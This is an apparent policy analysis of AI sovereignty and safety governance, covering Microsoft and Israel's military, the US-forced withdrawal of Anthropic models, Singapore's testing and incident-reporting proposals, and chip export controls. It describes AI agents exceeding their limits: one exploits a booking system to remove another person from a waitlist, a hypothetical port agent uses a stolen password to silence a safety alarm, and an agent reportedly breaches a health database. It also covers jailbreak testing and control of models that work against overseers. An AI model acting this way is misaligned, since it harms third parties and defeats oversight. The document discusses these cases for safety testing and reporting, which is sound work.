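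On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled some subscriptions used by a unit in Israel's defence ministry, including cloud storage and AI services. He thanked the Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not get without breaking its privacy promise to customers. A supplier that doesn't look at its customers' data can enforce a ban on mass surveillance only if someone else discovers a violation.

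By then, Unit 8200 had moved the archive of calls out of the Netherlands, according to the Guardian's sources. They said the move took place within days of the August article and that the unit planned to put the calls on Amazon's cloud. Neither the army nor Amazon responded to questions about this.

Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, which closed the inquiry in June 2026, confirms that the company still supplies the ministry with software, professional services, Azure storage and computing, and AI services such as translation. Microsoft also continues to help protect Israel's networks. The summary does not explicitly state that the ministry broke the terms of service, but people familiar with the matter told the Guardian that Microsoft had told Israeli officials it did.

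Microsoft treated its own staff more severely. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reported in May 2026 that Alon Haimovich, the head of Microsoft Israel, was leaving after investigators from headquarters examined the office's work for the defence ministry. Several managers responsible for governance had also left, and Microsoft France temporarily took over the Israeli business. The June summary doesn't mention these departures. It commits the company to stricter checks before signing national-security contracts, a review of how it handles employees with foreign security clearances, and an anonymous channel for concerns.

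The defence ministry's contract with Microsoft is due for renewal at the end of 2026, and both sides reportedly want to continue on a smaller scale. Globes cites estimates that defence units have already moved much of their cloud computing to Amazon and Google, leaving Microsoft mainly with simple applications such as desktop software.

### Lavender and the Gospel

The archive of calls is separate from the army's own AI targeting systems but connected to them. The Associated Press found that the army used Azure to transcribe, translate and process intercepted material, which it could then check against those systems, and vice versa, according to a report in Fortune. The two best-known systems are Lavender, which flags people, and the Gospel, which suggests buildings and other structures to attack. The table sorts the evidence about these systems and the archive by type.

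| | Testimony | Documents | The army's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lavender | Six intelligence officers told +972 Magazine and Local Call (April 2024) that it scored Gaza's residents on how likely they were to be militants and at its peak listed about 37,000 suspects | No leaked records known | It is a database for cross-checking intelligence, and a person's presence in it does not make them a lawful target |
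| The Gospel | Intelligence sources told the same outlets (November 2023) that it produced targets far faster than analysts could | The army described the system on its own website in November 2023 | It recommends targets, and a human analyst decides |
| Archive of calls | Three intelligence sources said officers used it to plan airstrikes in Gaza and to support arrests in the West Bank | Leaked Microsoft files on storage, planning and expected revenue | The army follows international law and its agreements with companies are legally supervised |

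The dispute is mainly over how effective the human check was, not whether the two systems exist. One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each person Lavender had flagged, mostly to confirm that the target was a man, and sources said the army knew that the system was wrong in about one case in ten. The army replied that analysts must examine each target independently and confirm that an attack would be lawful. The accounts of six people with first-hand experience are good evidence of how some teams worked early in the war, but they can't establish how the whole army worked. Outsiders also have no records they could use to check the error rate or the figure of 37,000.

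Nothing published suggests that Lavender or the Gospel depended on a frontier model. An army can rank people and buildings with much simpler software, using its own data on its own computers. Transcribing and translating millions of conversations is a more plausible use for rented AI. Microsoft could therefore make intelligence harder to prepare, but it could not switch off the targeting systems.

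### Terms of use compared with treaties

Microsoft's withdrawal suggests that a supplier's terms of use restrained the Israeli military more than any international agreement did. IHRB calls the withdrawal perhaps the first time since the war began that a major American technology company revoked the army's access to one of its products. Agreements on AI had no comparable effect. The UN General Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons don't bind Israel however it votes, and the Council of Europe's AI convention doesn't cover national defence. The Geneva Conventions do bind Israel, but no one can enforce them by cutting off a service, as Microsoft did with its terms.

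The claim is much weaker if "restrained" means the army behaved differently. There is no sign that Unit 8200 recorded fewer calls after September 2025 or that the army attacked fewer targets as a result. The unit lost a supplier and presumably some time and money, but it had moved the data before Microsoft acted.

It is also doubtful how much credit the terms deserve. They already applied while the archive grew from 2022 to 2025, but Microsoft did not enforce them. The leaks, employee protests and a demand from 60 investors for a review of how the company monitored misuse then put Microsoft under pressure. European law added to the pressure. Globes and IHRB both identify the servers in Europe as Microsoft's weak point, because they exposed the company to privacy and surveillance rules it could not waive. Israel's justice ministry had feared something similar in 2022.

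Unit 8200 would probably have kept its cloud service if it had stored the same archive on Nimbus servers from the beginning. Google and Amazon agreed to build data centres in Israel to keep Israeli government data out of reach of foreign regulators. Their contract reportedly rules out suspension, so although the articles would still have embarrassed the supplier, it would have had no contractual right to disconnect the unit.

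Because of the terms, one unit lost one supplier, but a government with enough bargaining power can have such terms removed in advance. Israel did this with two of the largest companies in the world, which is more influence over technology firms than most small states ever have. There is no evidence so far that other governments have copied the Nimbus clauses. If they did, Israel could claim to have set a norm, though hardly one that promotes safety.

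### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026

No contract protects a customer from its supplier's government. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic, a leading American AI company, withdraw its two most advanced models, whose hacking abilities worried the government. Anthropic restored them on 1 July.

Export controls are poorly suited to online models, which never leave the server. But if a government bars foreigners from using a model, a company that serves users worldwide through one service may find it easier to withdraw the model than to identify and exclude every foreign user. An executive order issued that month disclaimed any licensing requirement for AI models, but an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, concluded that the United States now had a licensing system in practice.

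For 19 days, companies in Tallinn, Singapore or Tel Aviv that had built a product on either model had to switch to a weaker or rival model, or wait. The number of companies affected and their losses do not appear to be public. The damage was probably limited, since the interruption was short and other models remained available. A hospital or water company that relied on one of the two models for its daily operations would have faced much more serious disruption in June.

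These customers also had less say than the Israeli defence ministry had in its dispute with Microsoft, which gave the ministry a chance to show that it had followed the terms. Anthropic's foreign customers had no such chance because they had not been accused of anything. There is no public sign that Israel's military partnership with the United States or Estonia's NATO membership earned either country an exemption. This was a small example of what a developer quoted by Wu in 2025 had wondered about, Western powers switching off their models.

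### Askal's warning and Israel's computers

On 9 November 2026 Erez Askal, Israel's AI chief, told a conference at Tel Aviv University that countries without a plan would lose much of their sovereignty to foreign companies within five to seven years. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel faces sovereignty threat from foreign AI control, AI chief warns* reports that Askal expected AI to run electricity, water and healthcare in the near future. A state that left this to foreign firms could lose control of basic services during a crisis. Askal wanted Israel to work with foreign companies while keeping control of the AI in its critical infrastructure.

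Israel has little computing power of its own for this. The planned national supercomputer would have about 4,000 processors. Spiro reports in *Israel building the foundations of a sovereign AI system* that the state is subsidising the use of 1,000 Nvidia B200 chips, with 70% of the capacity for companies that train models and 30% for basic research. Askal's directorate started with 120 million shekels, which would buy about 400 processors at the price implied by the Nagel Committee's plan, and it had to pay for much else.

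These numbers are far too small for training a frontier model, but Askal's aim may not require that, because running a model for a water company takes vastly less computing power than training one. Israel could adapt a model whose developer has published the weights and run it on computers in Israel, and nobody abroad could then withdraw it. The model would be less capable than the best American ones, which is a reasonable trade-off for protecting the water supply but a less attractive one for a start-up competing with American firms. The Nagel Committee's plan included a Hebrew language model, which Israel could have controlled from the start, but it was missing from the measures that The Jerusalem Post listed in August 2026.

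Spiro is more optimistic and argues that local computing power lets Israel negotiate from strength, though some of the evidence suggests otherwise. Foreign buyers accounted for 98% of the value of mergers and acquisitions in Israeli technology. Spiro treats this as a sign of health, but selling its most valuable companies abroad does not obviously make a country more independent.

The chips are American too, but Israel would still be less dependent if it owned them. Although the United States could refuse to sell Israel the next generation, it would find it hard to disable processors already running in an Israeli data centre. Israel would then be vulnerable every few years, when the machines need replacing, instead of every day.

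The Israeli defence ministry's recent move from Microsoft to Amazon and Google gave it servers on Israeli soil and suppliers that reportedly promised not to leave. But both companies are still subject to American export controls, and Israel's contract with them does not bind the US Commerce Department.

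## Singapore's AI safety institutions and proposals

Singapore also gets its most capable AI models from American companies, but it has no publicly known contract like Nimbus to stop them from cutting off its access. Since 2022 its government has tried to influence how companies and other states test AI. It began with free software and handbooks, and in 2026 it turned to international rules.

The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a civilian agency under the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI), handles most of this work. IMDA both promotes the industry and helps to write its rules. It describes its job as fostering growth in the technology and media sectors "in concert with progressive regulations".

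### AI Verify and the playbook

IMDA and Singapore's data-protection commission launched AI Verify in May 2022. Companies use the toolkit to check their own AI systems against eleven principles, including fairness, robustness and human oversight. The toolkit's software tests what can be measured, and the company answers questions and supplies documents for the rest. For example, a bank could test its loan-scoring model on past applications to see whether it wrongly rejects women more often than men, then document who can overrule the model. AI Verify puts both results in a report but sets no pass mark, so the bank decides whether a gap is acceptable.

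The first version of AI Verify could test models that classify or score things, but not the large language models that became popular a few months later. In June 2023 Singapore published the code and set up the AI Verify Foundation to maintain it, with Google, IBM and Microsoft among the leading members. A second toolkit, Project Moonshot, followed in 2024 to test language models.

AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks for a user, need different tests. AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) describes a guide that IMDA released on 14 October 2026. Under the guide, testers identify risks, design tests, analyse the results and logs, and then keep monitoring and retesting. They look at everything an agent does during a task as well as its final output. IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, gave the example of an agent that exploited a flaw in a gym's booking system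 to remove another person from a waiting list. A test that checked only whether the user got a place would have counted this as a success.

On the same day, the AI Verify Foundation accredited its first five testing firms, including PwC Singapore. Accreditation lasts a year and covers only the kinds of testing in which a firm has shown competence. Outside testing is an improvement on companies checking themselves, but the scheme helps businesses find a tester and does not require them to hire one.

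Singapore and Rwanda launched the AI Playbook for Small States at the United Nations in September 2024 for governments in the Forum of Small States. It collects members' experience of developing and governing AI with few staff and little money. Singapore's digital minister says in *Closing Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at the United Nations* (2026) that the country became the forum's convener more than 30 years ago and that the forum still has about 108 members.

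The forum's 108 governments make up more than half of the UN's membership, well above the third that Finnemore and Sikkink considered the usual minimum for a norm to start spreading by itself. But the playbook offers a range of practices to choose from, with no single rule that they could all adopt. The forum also doesn't include the United States and China, and a rule on frontier models would achieve little without them.

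### The safety institute and its joint tests

In May 2024 Singapore made the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University its national AI safety institute. The centre had opened in 2022 with S$50 million, while Britain's institute started with £100 million for frontier AI alone. The Singaporean institute works on testing, safe model design, ways to check where content comes from, and policy.

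Neither the institute nor IMDA is part of the armed forces, and no public evidence links their work to Singapore's schemes for cyber conscripts. Some former cyber conscripts may now work at the two bodies, but the schemes are too recent to be a likely explanation for how that work began.

In November 2024 Singapore agreed to work with Britain on AI safety. MDDI's *New Singapore UK Agreement to Strengthen Global AI Safety and Governance* ties the agreement to the aims of an international network of safety institutes, which seeks to align its members' research, standards and testing. The same month, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a first joint test on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, mainly to compare their methods.

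In early 2025, Singapore led the second joint test, which measured whether models are as safe in other languages as in English. A model may refuse a dangerous request in English but answer it in Swahili, because developers usually have far more English material for safety training. The participants came from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and Britain. They described their work in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*.

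The institutes tested two models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 27B, in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts covering privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards. Another language model judged whether each answer was acceptable, and people who knew the language also checked answers.

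The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm, and tended to be slightly lower outside English. The automatic judge's reliability also varied by language, so an institute that relied on it everywhere to save money could miss failures in the languages where it is least reliable. The institutes recommended translations that fit the local culture and clearer instructions for the human checkers.

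This work suits a small state with four official languages. A single institute would struggle to find qualified speakers of all ten languages, and the work does not require a frontier laboratory. A third exercise later in 2025 moved on to AI agents. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led those on cybersecurity.

Unlike pre-deployment testing, the second test covered two models that were already public, so its results came too late to delay either release. The institutes did not need permission to run the models because the developers had released the weights, but Singapore would need the companies' consent to test the best American models before release.

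### The Singapore Consensus

In April 2025, during a large machine-learning conference in Singapore, the government hosted a separate meeting on what AI safety researchers should study. The meeting produced the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities. *Strengthening global AI safety*, an article by IMDA officials for the OECD, reports that more than 100 experts from 11 countries contributed to the text. They included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and researchers from Tsinghua University in Beijing.

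The Consensus divides research into three areas:

- **Risk assessment:** finding out what a model can do and how much harm could follow, for example by testing whether it helps a novice to make a biological weapon.
- **Development:** building models that behave as intended, which includes specifying the right behaviour, training for it and verifying the result.
- **Control:** watching systems in use and stepping in when they misbehave, even if a system works against its overseers.

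The areas overlap on purpose, so that monitoring might catch a fault that the earlier tests missed.

American and Chinese laboratories are rivals, so the Consensus looks for research that a company would want its competitors to have too. Aircraft makers similarly share some safety findings because a crash of one company's plane hurts the whole industry. Better ways to measure dangerous capabilities are a good candidate for sharing. A training method that made a model more capable as well as safer would be harder to share.

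It is much easier to agree on research topics than on rules. The participants did not promise to fund any of the work or to hold back a model that failed a test, and most of them did not speak for a government. The meeting did bring Singapore recognition. In Teo's *Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026), the moderator cites the Consensus as evidence that Singapore has been at the forefront of AI governance. For the norm-setter test, better evidence would be a foreign research agency or laboratory changing its plans because of the Consensus.

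### What Microsoft and Anthropic agreed to

Two agreements in 2026 brought Singapore closer to the companies that control frontier models. IMDA signed the first, with Microsoft, on 12 June, the day the United States made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models.

Singapore was concerned about another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of serious flaws in operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic had given it only to selected firms so they could fix their software. Lee reports in *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI* (2026) that IMDA approved of this because early access lets "trusted partners" strengthen their defences. Singapore would probably like to be one of those partners.

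Under Singapore's agreement with Microsoft, the two sides will develop tests together, including tests of AI agents and of safety in several languages, and share research findings, according to TechNode Global. They will also "explore a framework" for how governments and infrastructure operators could use frontier models for safety and security testing, and write a white paper on what these users need and what model providers would have to consider.

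Microsoft would be an unusual source of access in any case. It has its own models but, as IMDA acknowledged, is not a leading developer on the level of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. It sells models from many other companies through its cloud, but probably could not show Singapore an unreleased one without the developer's consent. Microsoft has similar agreements with the British and American institutes.

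Anthropic is a more important partner for this purpose. It signed a memorandum with MDDI on 14 October 2026, when it opened an office in Singapore. The memorandum includes technical exchanges on model evaluation, testing standards and incident response, according to *Anthropic opens a Singapore office and signs an AI safety MOU* (Constantin, 2026). It also covers economic research and the use of AI by businesses and the public sector.

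According to Young and Yeo (2026), in *Anthropic works to bring frontier AI models ‘on soil’ in Singapore*, Anthropic's regional head of policy, Michael Sellitto, said the memorandum covered testing and evaluation but gave Singapore no priority access to frontier models before their commercial release. Singapore's experts can therefore discuss testing methods with Anthropic, but they have no right to test models before release or to delay them. Singaporean organisations can apply to Anthropic's cyber-verification programme like anyone else.

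Anthropic also wants to run its frontier models "on soil" in Singapore, though it gave no date. Local servers might reduce delays and reassure banks about where their data goes. They would not obviously protect customers from an American order like the one in June, because Anthropic would still have to obey it.

The terms do not appear to be special treatment for Singapore, since Anthropic's agreement with the Australian Government promises similar technical exchanges with Australia's safety institute. But the Singaporean state is also an investor in Anthropic and a customer, as well as a partner in evaluating its models. Koh (2026), in *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety*, notes that Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, GIC, led a $30 billion funding round for Anthropic in February 2026, and that more than 1,500 government technology officers use Anthropic's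 coding tool. These ties give Singapore several ways to get the company's attention, and a financial reason to hope that the evaluations go well.

### The framework convention

Vivian Balakrishnan, Singapore's foreign minister, told the UN General Assembly on 26 September 2026 that governments should look at every option, including "the idea of a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". The headline of Garekar's report on the speech, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (2026), is stronger than his wording. In a conversation at the Asia Society in New York, he asked, "Do we need a UN convention on AI?" and cited the treaties on the law of the sea and climate change as examples, according to Prokerala's *Singapore urges UN convention on AI risks* (2026).

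To formally propose a treaty, Singapore would normally have to find co-sponsors for a resolution that sets up negotiations, win a vote on it and then circulate a draft. It does not appear to have done any of this. The speech is a way to test how other governments react, at a stage when a foreign minister can still drop the idea without embarrassment.

Balakrishnan was more definite about why states need rules, naming three dangers: people could lose control of autonomous systems, criminals or terrorists could use AI to make weapons of mass destruction, and AI could disrupt politics and the economy. He did not want development to stop, saying it was too late for that given the rivalry between the superpowers and the money at stake for companies that already have frontier models.

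Balakrishnan asked for rigorous testing before deployment, clear limits on what autonomous systems may do, and ways to intervene when they misbehave. He compared these rules to traffic lights, which drivers understand in New York, Beijing or Singapore. Later agreements under a framework convention could settle details such as which tests a model must pass. He also wanted every state to have a meaningful stake, whether or not it has advanced models.

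The speech suggested that an international institution might also be needed, and gave the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as examples. The ITU coordinates radio frequencies and satellite orbits and publishes technical standards for networks. Most of these standards are voluntary, but companies follow them because equipment that doesn't meet them may not connect to other companies' equipment. The IAEA also publishes safety standards, but it is better known for its inspectors, who check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

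Balakrishnan spoke of "setting common technical standards", which is closer to the ITU's role. An ITU for AI could define a common way to measure whether a model can help someone break into a power station. But companies would have less reason to use its standards than they have in telecommunications, because an AI model that has skipped a safety test still works.

An IAEA for AI would be harder because it would have to enforce rules. Inspectors can track uranium by weighing it, but that wouldn't work for a model's weights, which anyone with the file can copy. The nuclear system also has a political weakness. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires states without nuclear weapons to accept inspections, while the five recognised nuclear powers choose which facilities to open. A similar bargain over AI would exempt the United States and China from mandatory inspections.

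The treaties that Balakrishnan mentioned at the Asia Society are mixed precedents. Singapore helped to deliver the law of the sea convention, as its diplomat Tommy Koh presided over the last stage of the negotiations. But those talks took nine years, and the United States has still not joined the treaty. The climate convention dates from 1992, but the first binding targets for cutting emissions took effect only in 2005. If a convention on AI took as long, it would apply to models that have not yet been built. A body that could update technical rules without a new treaty each time would help, if the states with frontier laboratories agreed to create it.

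### Wong's incident-reporting pilot

Prime Minister Lawrence Wong made a smaller and more concrete proposal on 28 October 2026, at an online meeting of leaders hosted by Norway and Finland. AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026) reports that Wong wanted governments to share information about serious AI incidents and near misses, as they do in aviation. Wong said the world learns about the safety of frontier models from their developers, although the businesses and governments that use the models also see failures. Many of these failures cause no harm, so there may be no existing duty to report them.

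Suppose a port in Singapore uses an AI agent to schedule crane repairs. The agent is allowed to read the safety system's records but not change its settings. An alarm keeps delaying one of the repairs, so the agent takes an engineer's password from an old maintenance log, signs in and prepares a command to silence the alarm. A supervisor notices and stops the agent. No crane has moved and nobody is hurt.

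Wong's pilot would start with a common set of incident categories and a list of information to share. The port's case might go under "agent exceeded its permissions", with details of the model, what it was allowed to do, what it did and how someone noticed.

The participating countries would then work out how to collect and exchange reports securely. For example, a Singaporean agency might remove the port's name before sending the report to its foreign counterparts through a protected channel. Security matters because the report describes a way to break into a port.

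The trial would show whether this works. For example, Norway might have a similar report from a ferry company that used the same model, but have filed it as a cyberattack because the agent used someone else's password. Officials searching by category would miss the match. Once they had fixed the categories, they could compare the two reports and suspect a fault in the model, whereas each report alone looked like carelessness with passwords. The governments could then warn other operators and question the developer. They would consider a wider framework only after such experience.

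The OECD's common framework for reporting AI incidents, published in 2025, provides part of the groundwork, and Wong urged governments to build on existing efforts. Wong also suggested that small groups of interested countries from different regions lead specific parts of the work. A pilot could then begin without the agreement of every country at the meeting, which 22 states and the European Commission attended.

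The comparison with aviation is imperfect because accident investigators can examine the wreckage and the flight recorder, while the evidence about an AI agent may be on the developer's servers. Pilots also report their own mistakes because many countries protect them from punishment if they do. A port that admits its agent nearly disabled an alarm might reasonably fear the reaction of its customers, insurer and regulator. The reported outline of the pilot project does not cover such protection or who would run the exchange.

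Singapore has also been asking developers for faster warnings. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian health database, but the public learned of it only in September, from Australia's prime minister. AsiaOne's *Govt seeking co-operation with frontier AI firms on transparency and early warning* (2026) reports that K Shanmugam, Singapore's coordinating minister for national security, met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Amazon in October. His main request was that governments should know in real time what has happened. Sellitto replied for Anthropic the next day that it would share information about incidents "as quickly as we responsibly can", which leaves the timing to the company.

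### Who has adopted Singapore's proposals

Singapore's clearest influence on other governments' texts comes from a voluntary framework for companies that use AI, which it published in 2019, before its work on frontier AI. The guide that the ten members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) endorsed in February 2024 closely follows the framework, including its four main topics. The guide is also voluntary and deals with ordinary commercial AI, so it isn't quite enough for Singapore to meet the test for a norm-setter. But it shows that Singapore's neighbours will adopt a text modelled on its own.

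| Proposal | What others have done with it | Norm-setter? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Verify (2022) | Companies have used it; American officials helped to map it onto their own risk framework in 2023 | Partly: firms adopted it, but no foreign law is known to require it |
| Playbook for Small States (2024) | Rwanda launched it with Singapore | No: it contains no common rule |
| Multilingual joint testing (2025) | Institutes and officials from eight other places took part | Partly: they used the method together, but may not have kept it |
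| Singapore Consensus (2025) | More than 100 experts supported it | Not shown: no known change in anyone's research funding |
| Framework convention (September 2026) | Others have made similar calls | No: there is no draft to adopt |
| Incident-reporting pilot (October 2026) | No country has publicly committed itself to it | Too early |

Similar calls from other leaders are poor evidence of Singapore's influence. Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdogan, also asked for a common legal framework for AI during the same General Assembly. In November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called on countries to agree on a framework for managing AI risks within a year. According to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026), they could begin with safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight. Balakrishnan had asked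 for much the same in September, but so had many other people, and there is no sign that Guterres took the list from Singapore.

The joint test comes closest to norm-setting for frontier AI, because foreign institutes ran tests that Singapore organised. It would count as norm-setting if, for example, the Kenyan or Korean institute now routinely tested new models in the same way. Singapore's signature on the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, a declaration that Finland and Norway led in September 2026, shows support for a norm that other states proposed.

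### Voluntary rules and business

Almost all of Singapore's domestic AI safety measures are voluntary. It has no general AI law, AI Verify has no pass mark, and companies do not have to follow the guide to testing agents. A critic could say that this suits a country whose economy depends on hosting foreign technology firms.

There is plenty of evidence that Singapore has a commercial motive not to scare off the companies that make AI models. Galvez's *Singapore launches national AI programs, new council to drive sector-wide deployment* (2026) describes a government strategy of fast adoption, tax incentives and regulatory sandboxes, which let companies try out products under relaxed rules. MDDI's *OpenAI launches Applied AI Lab in Singapore* reports that OpenAI has committed more than S$300 million to Singapore, and EDB's *Singapore grows AI ecosystem for real world deployment* reports that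 Google has a national partnership with the government. In June 2026, Wong said that Singapore's advantage lay in testing, refining and scaling AI applications, according to The Online Citizen's *Wong positions Singapore as AI application hub as global order fractures* (2026).

Singapore's ministers argue that AI safety serves commercial interests. Balakrishnan told the UN that rules give people the confidence to "move faster and more effectively". In Lee's *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting* (2026), Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state, gives the example of an AI agent that buys something for a customer. Someone has to know who authorised the purchase and who is responsible if it goes wrong, so traceability is becoming one of the "requirements for commerce". Tan also argues that countries need not regulate AI in the same way, as long as they agree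 on how to evaluate models, when to add safeguards and how to report incidents.

This reply works well for risks that customers notice. A bank will pay for tests that stop its chatbot from giving away account details, but it has much less reason to pay for a test of whether the underlying model could help someone make a pathogen, because the harm would fall on other people. Voluntary testing is therefore weakest for the dangers that Balakrishnan listed in New York.

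Singapore's better defence is that it lacks the power to do more. "We are all now dependent on these major tech companies," Shanmugam said in October. If Singapore, with about six million people, demanded to test every frontier model before release, developers could release the models everywhere else first. Constantin points out that the European Union, with a far larger market, has the legal power to request access to frontier models and has still struggled to get it, including for Anthropic's Mythos. Europe's difficulties suggest that a Singaporean law alone would achieve little, though they don't prove that law is useless, since the EU's regulator is new and can keep pressing for access.

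Singapore is not opposed to binding rules in principle. In 2024 it banned deepfakes of candidates during elections. A framework convention would also bind the states that joined it, but it would place few demands on Singapore because its main duties would presumably fall on countries with frontier laboratories.

The government could do more at home without passing a law. It buys a great deal of AI, and before buying a frontier model it could require the developer to give the safety institute its test results or let the institute run its own tests. Some developers might refuse, but they would lose a prominent customer, and other governments could copy the requirement into their own contracts. That would also give Singapore a much stronger claim to setting norms.

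## Singapore and the trade in AI chips

Chips are one of the few ingredients of frontier AI that a government can count and stop at a border, unlike a model's weights or an engineer's know-how. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips, which very few companies can make. The American company Nvidia designs most of them, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan, partly with American machines and software.

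The United States has used this position since October 2022 to limit the computing power that Chinese companies can get, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Singapore makes none of the most advanced chips and uses few, but it matters because Nvidia has billed more than a fifth of its sales there and prosecutors say that several Singaporean companies lied to obtain servers that may have contained Nvidia's chips.

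### How an American rule reaches a Singaporean company

American export controls still apply to goods after they are sold abroad. If a company in Singapore buys servers from the American manufacturer Dell and later wants to resell them to a Chinese firm, it needs an American licence, just as Dell would have needed one to ship them to China directly. The resale counts as a "re-export" even though no American takes part in it. Passing the servers to another company inside Singapore can also require a licence.

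Under its "foreign direct product" rules, the United States claims authority over some goods made abroad with American technology. The law firm Holland & Knight (2024) explains that each rule covers certain products and certain destinations, uses or buyers. The rule for advanced AI chips covers every destination, so a chip from a Taiwanese factory is still under American control when it reaches Singapore.

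The United States can put foreign companies on its Entity List, even though its agents can't raid a warehouse in Singapore. It listed the Israeli spyware firm NSO, and it added some Singaporean entities in December 2024. For a business that needs Nvidia's next generation of chips, losing its suppliers may be worse than a fine. American prosecutors also bring criminal cases. A joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) reports 17 defendants in six investigations into chip smuggling worth billions of dollars.

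### Billed in Singapore, delivered elsewhere

Chips can be billed to Singapore without being shipped there. For example, an American cloud company might buy chips for all its data centres through a subsidiary in Singapore. The chips would travel from Taiwan to a server factory in Mexico and then to Texas, but a seller that classifies revenue by billing address would record a sale to Singapore.

The *Press Statement on Whether DeepSeek Gained Access to US Export-Controlled Chips* (2025) from Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry cites an Nvidia filing in which Singapore accounted for about 22% of revenue, although "shipments to Singapore were insignificant". Tan See Leng, then second minister for trade, told parliament that deliveries to Singapore made up less than 1% of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to October 2024 (Heijmans, 2025). A later filing, quoted by Wccftech, again gives 22%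 for the quarter to July 2025 and says that customers use Singapore "to centralize invoicing".

The dollar amounts in the table come from applying these percentages to the total revenue that Nvidia reported.

| Quarter ending | Nvidia's total revenue | Billed in Singapore | Delivered to Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | $35.1 billion | 22%, or about $7.7 billion | Under 1%, or less than $351 million |
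| July 2025 | $46.7 billion | 22%, or about $10.3 billion | Less than $467 million, if the share was still under 1% |

In the first of these quarters, the hardware that arrived in Singapore was worth less than 5% of the amount billed there. Nvidia's annual report for the year to January 2026 doesn't update this comparison because it sorts revenue by where customers are headquartered, according to edgar.tools' *Segment Information*. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said in November 2026 that the vast majority of advanced chips recorded as sales to Singapore never enter the country, according to Tham's *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* (2026).

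The figures refute the idea that a fifth of Nvidia's chips disappear into Singapore, but they don't rule out smuggling through the country. If the delivery figure covers only what Nvidia itself shipped, it would miss servers that Dell assembled in another country and sold to a Singaporean firm. Even 1%, or $351 million, would buy more than 11,000 chips at $30,000 each.

### The server fraud case

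In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released an AI tool that wiped about $1 trillion off the value of American technology shares. American lawmakers then singled out Singapore and urged the White House to impose strict licensing on countries that would not crack down on shipments to China, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). Singaporean police, who had received an anonymous tip about servers going to Malaysia, raided several premises on 26 February and charged three men with fraud the next day.

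K Shanmugam, then Singapore's minister for home affairs, explained the case on 3 March (Ministry of Home Affairs, *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam*, 2025). The American suppliers Dell and Supermicro had sold the servers to companies in Singapore, which sent them to Malaysia. The authorities thought that the servers might contain Nvidia chips and that Malaysia might not be their final destination. Asked about China and DeepSeek, Shanmugam declined to speculate. He said that the tip had not come from any government and that the United States had made no request.

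Two of the three men, Alan Wei and Aaron Woon, were the chief executive and head of sales of the Aperia Group, according to *Nvidia chips case* (Chua, 2026). The police charged Aperia's chief financial officer, Jenny Lim, in April 2026. Prosecutors allege that between November 2023 and February 2025, Wei, Woon and Lim told Dell, Supermicro and the Taiwanese manufacturer Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers. The third man, Li Ming, allegedly told Supermicro that his company, Luxuriate Your Life, would keep its servers and lease them out. Suppliers rely on such statements to decide whether they need an American licence.

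In July 2026 prosecutors added charges, including money laundering, and charged companies for the first time. The four companies are Luxuriate Your Life and three from the Aperia Group. Each fraud charge carries up to 20 years in prison for an individual. Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026) reports that the police barred the sale of a house worth about S$55 million and seized about S$1 million from bank accounts. Taipei Times (2026) values the house, which is Wei's, at US$42.4 million. The police allege that about S$38 million of the money for the house came from crime.

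On 13 November prosecutors brought 41 money-laundering charges against a fifth person, Shi Bingzhe. Shi held senior posts at two companies that allegedly acquired 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions. Those two companies brought the number of firms in court to six. The announcements of the charges don't give the servers' total value, though prosecutors told a court in March 2025 that the case involved about US$390 million. There had been no verdict by mid-November 2026, and the authorities had not publicly established where the servers went after Malaysia.

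### Singapore's law and other countries' controls

Singapore's own export-control law, the Strategic Goods (Control) Act, took effect in 2003. Companies need a permit from Singapore Customs to export listed weapons and dual-use goods or to send listed technology abroad. The law also covers some brokering and some goods that only pass through the port. A catch-all provision extends it to unlisted items that could help build nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

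Singapore takes its export control lists from international regimes such as the Wassenaar Arrangement, but the United States set its limits on AI chips outside those regimes. A server can therefore need an American licence but no Singaporean permit, although some powerful servers fall under older entries for fast computers on Singapore's lists.

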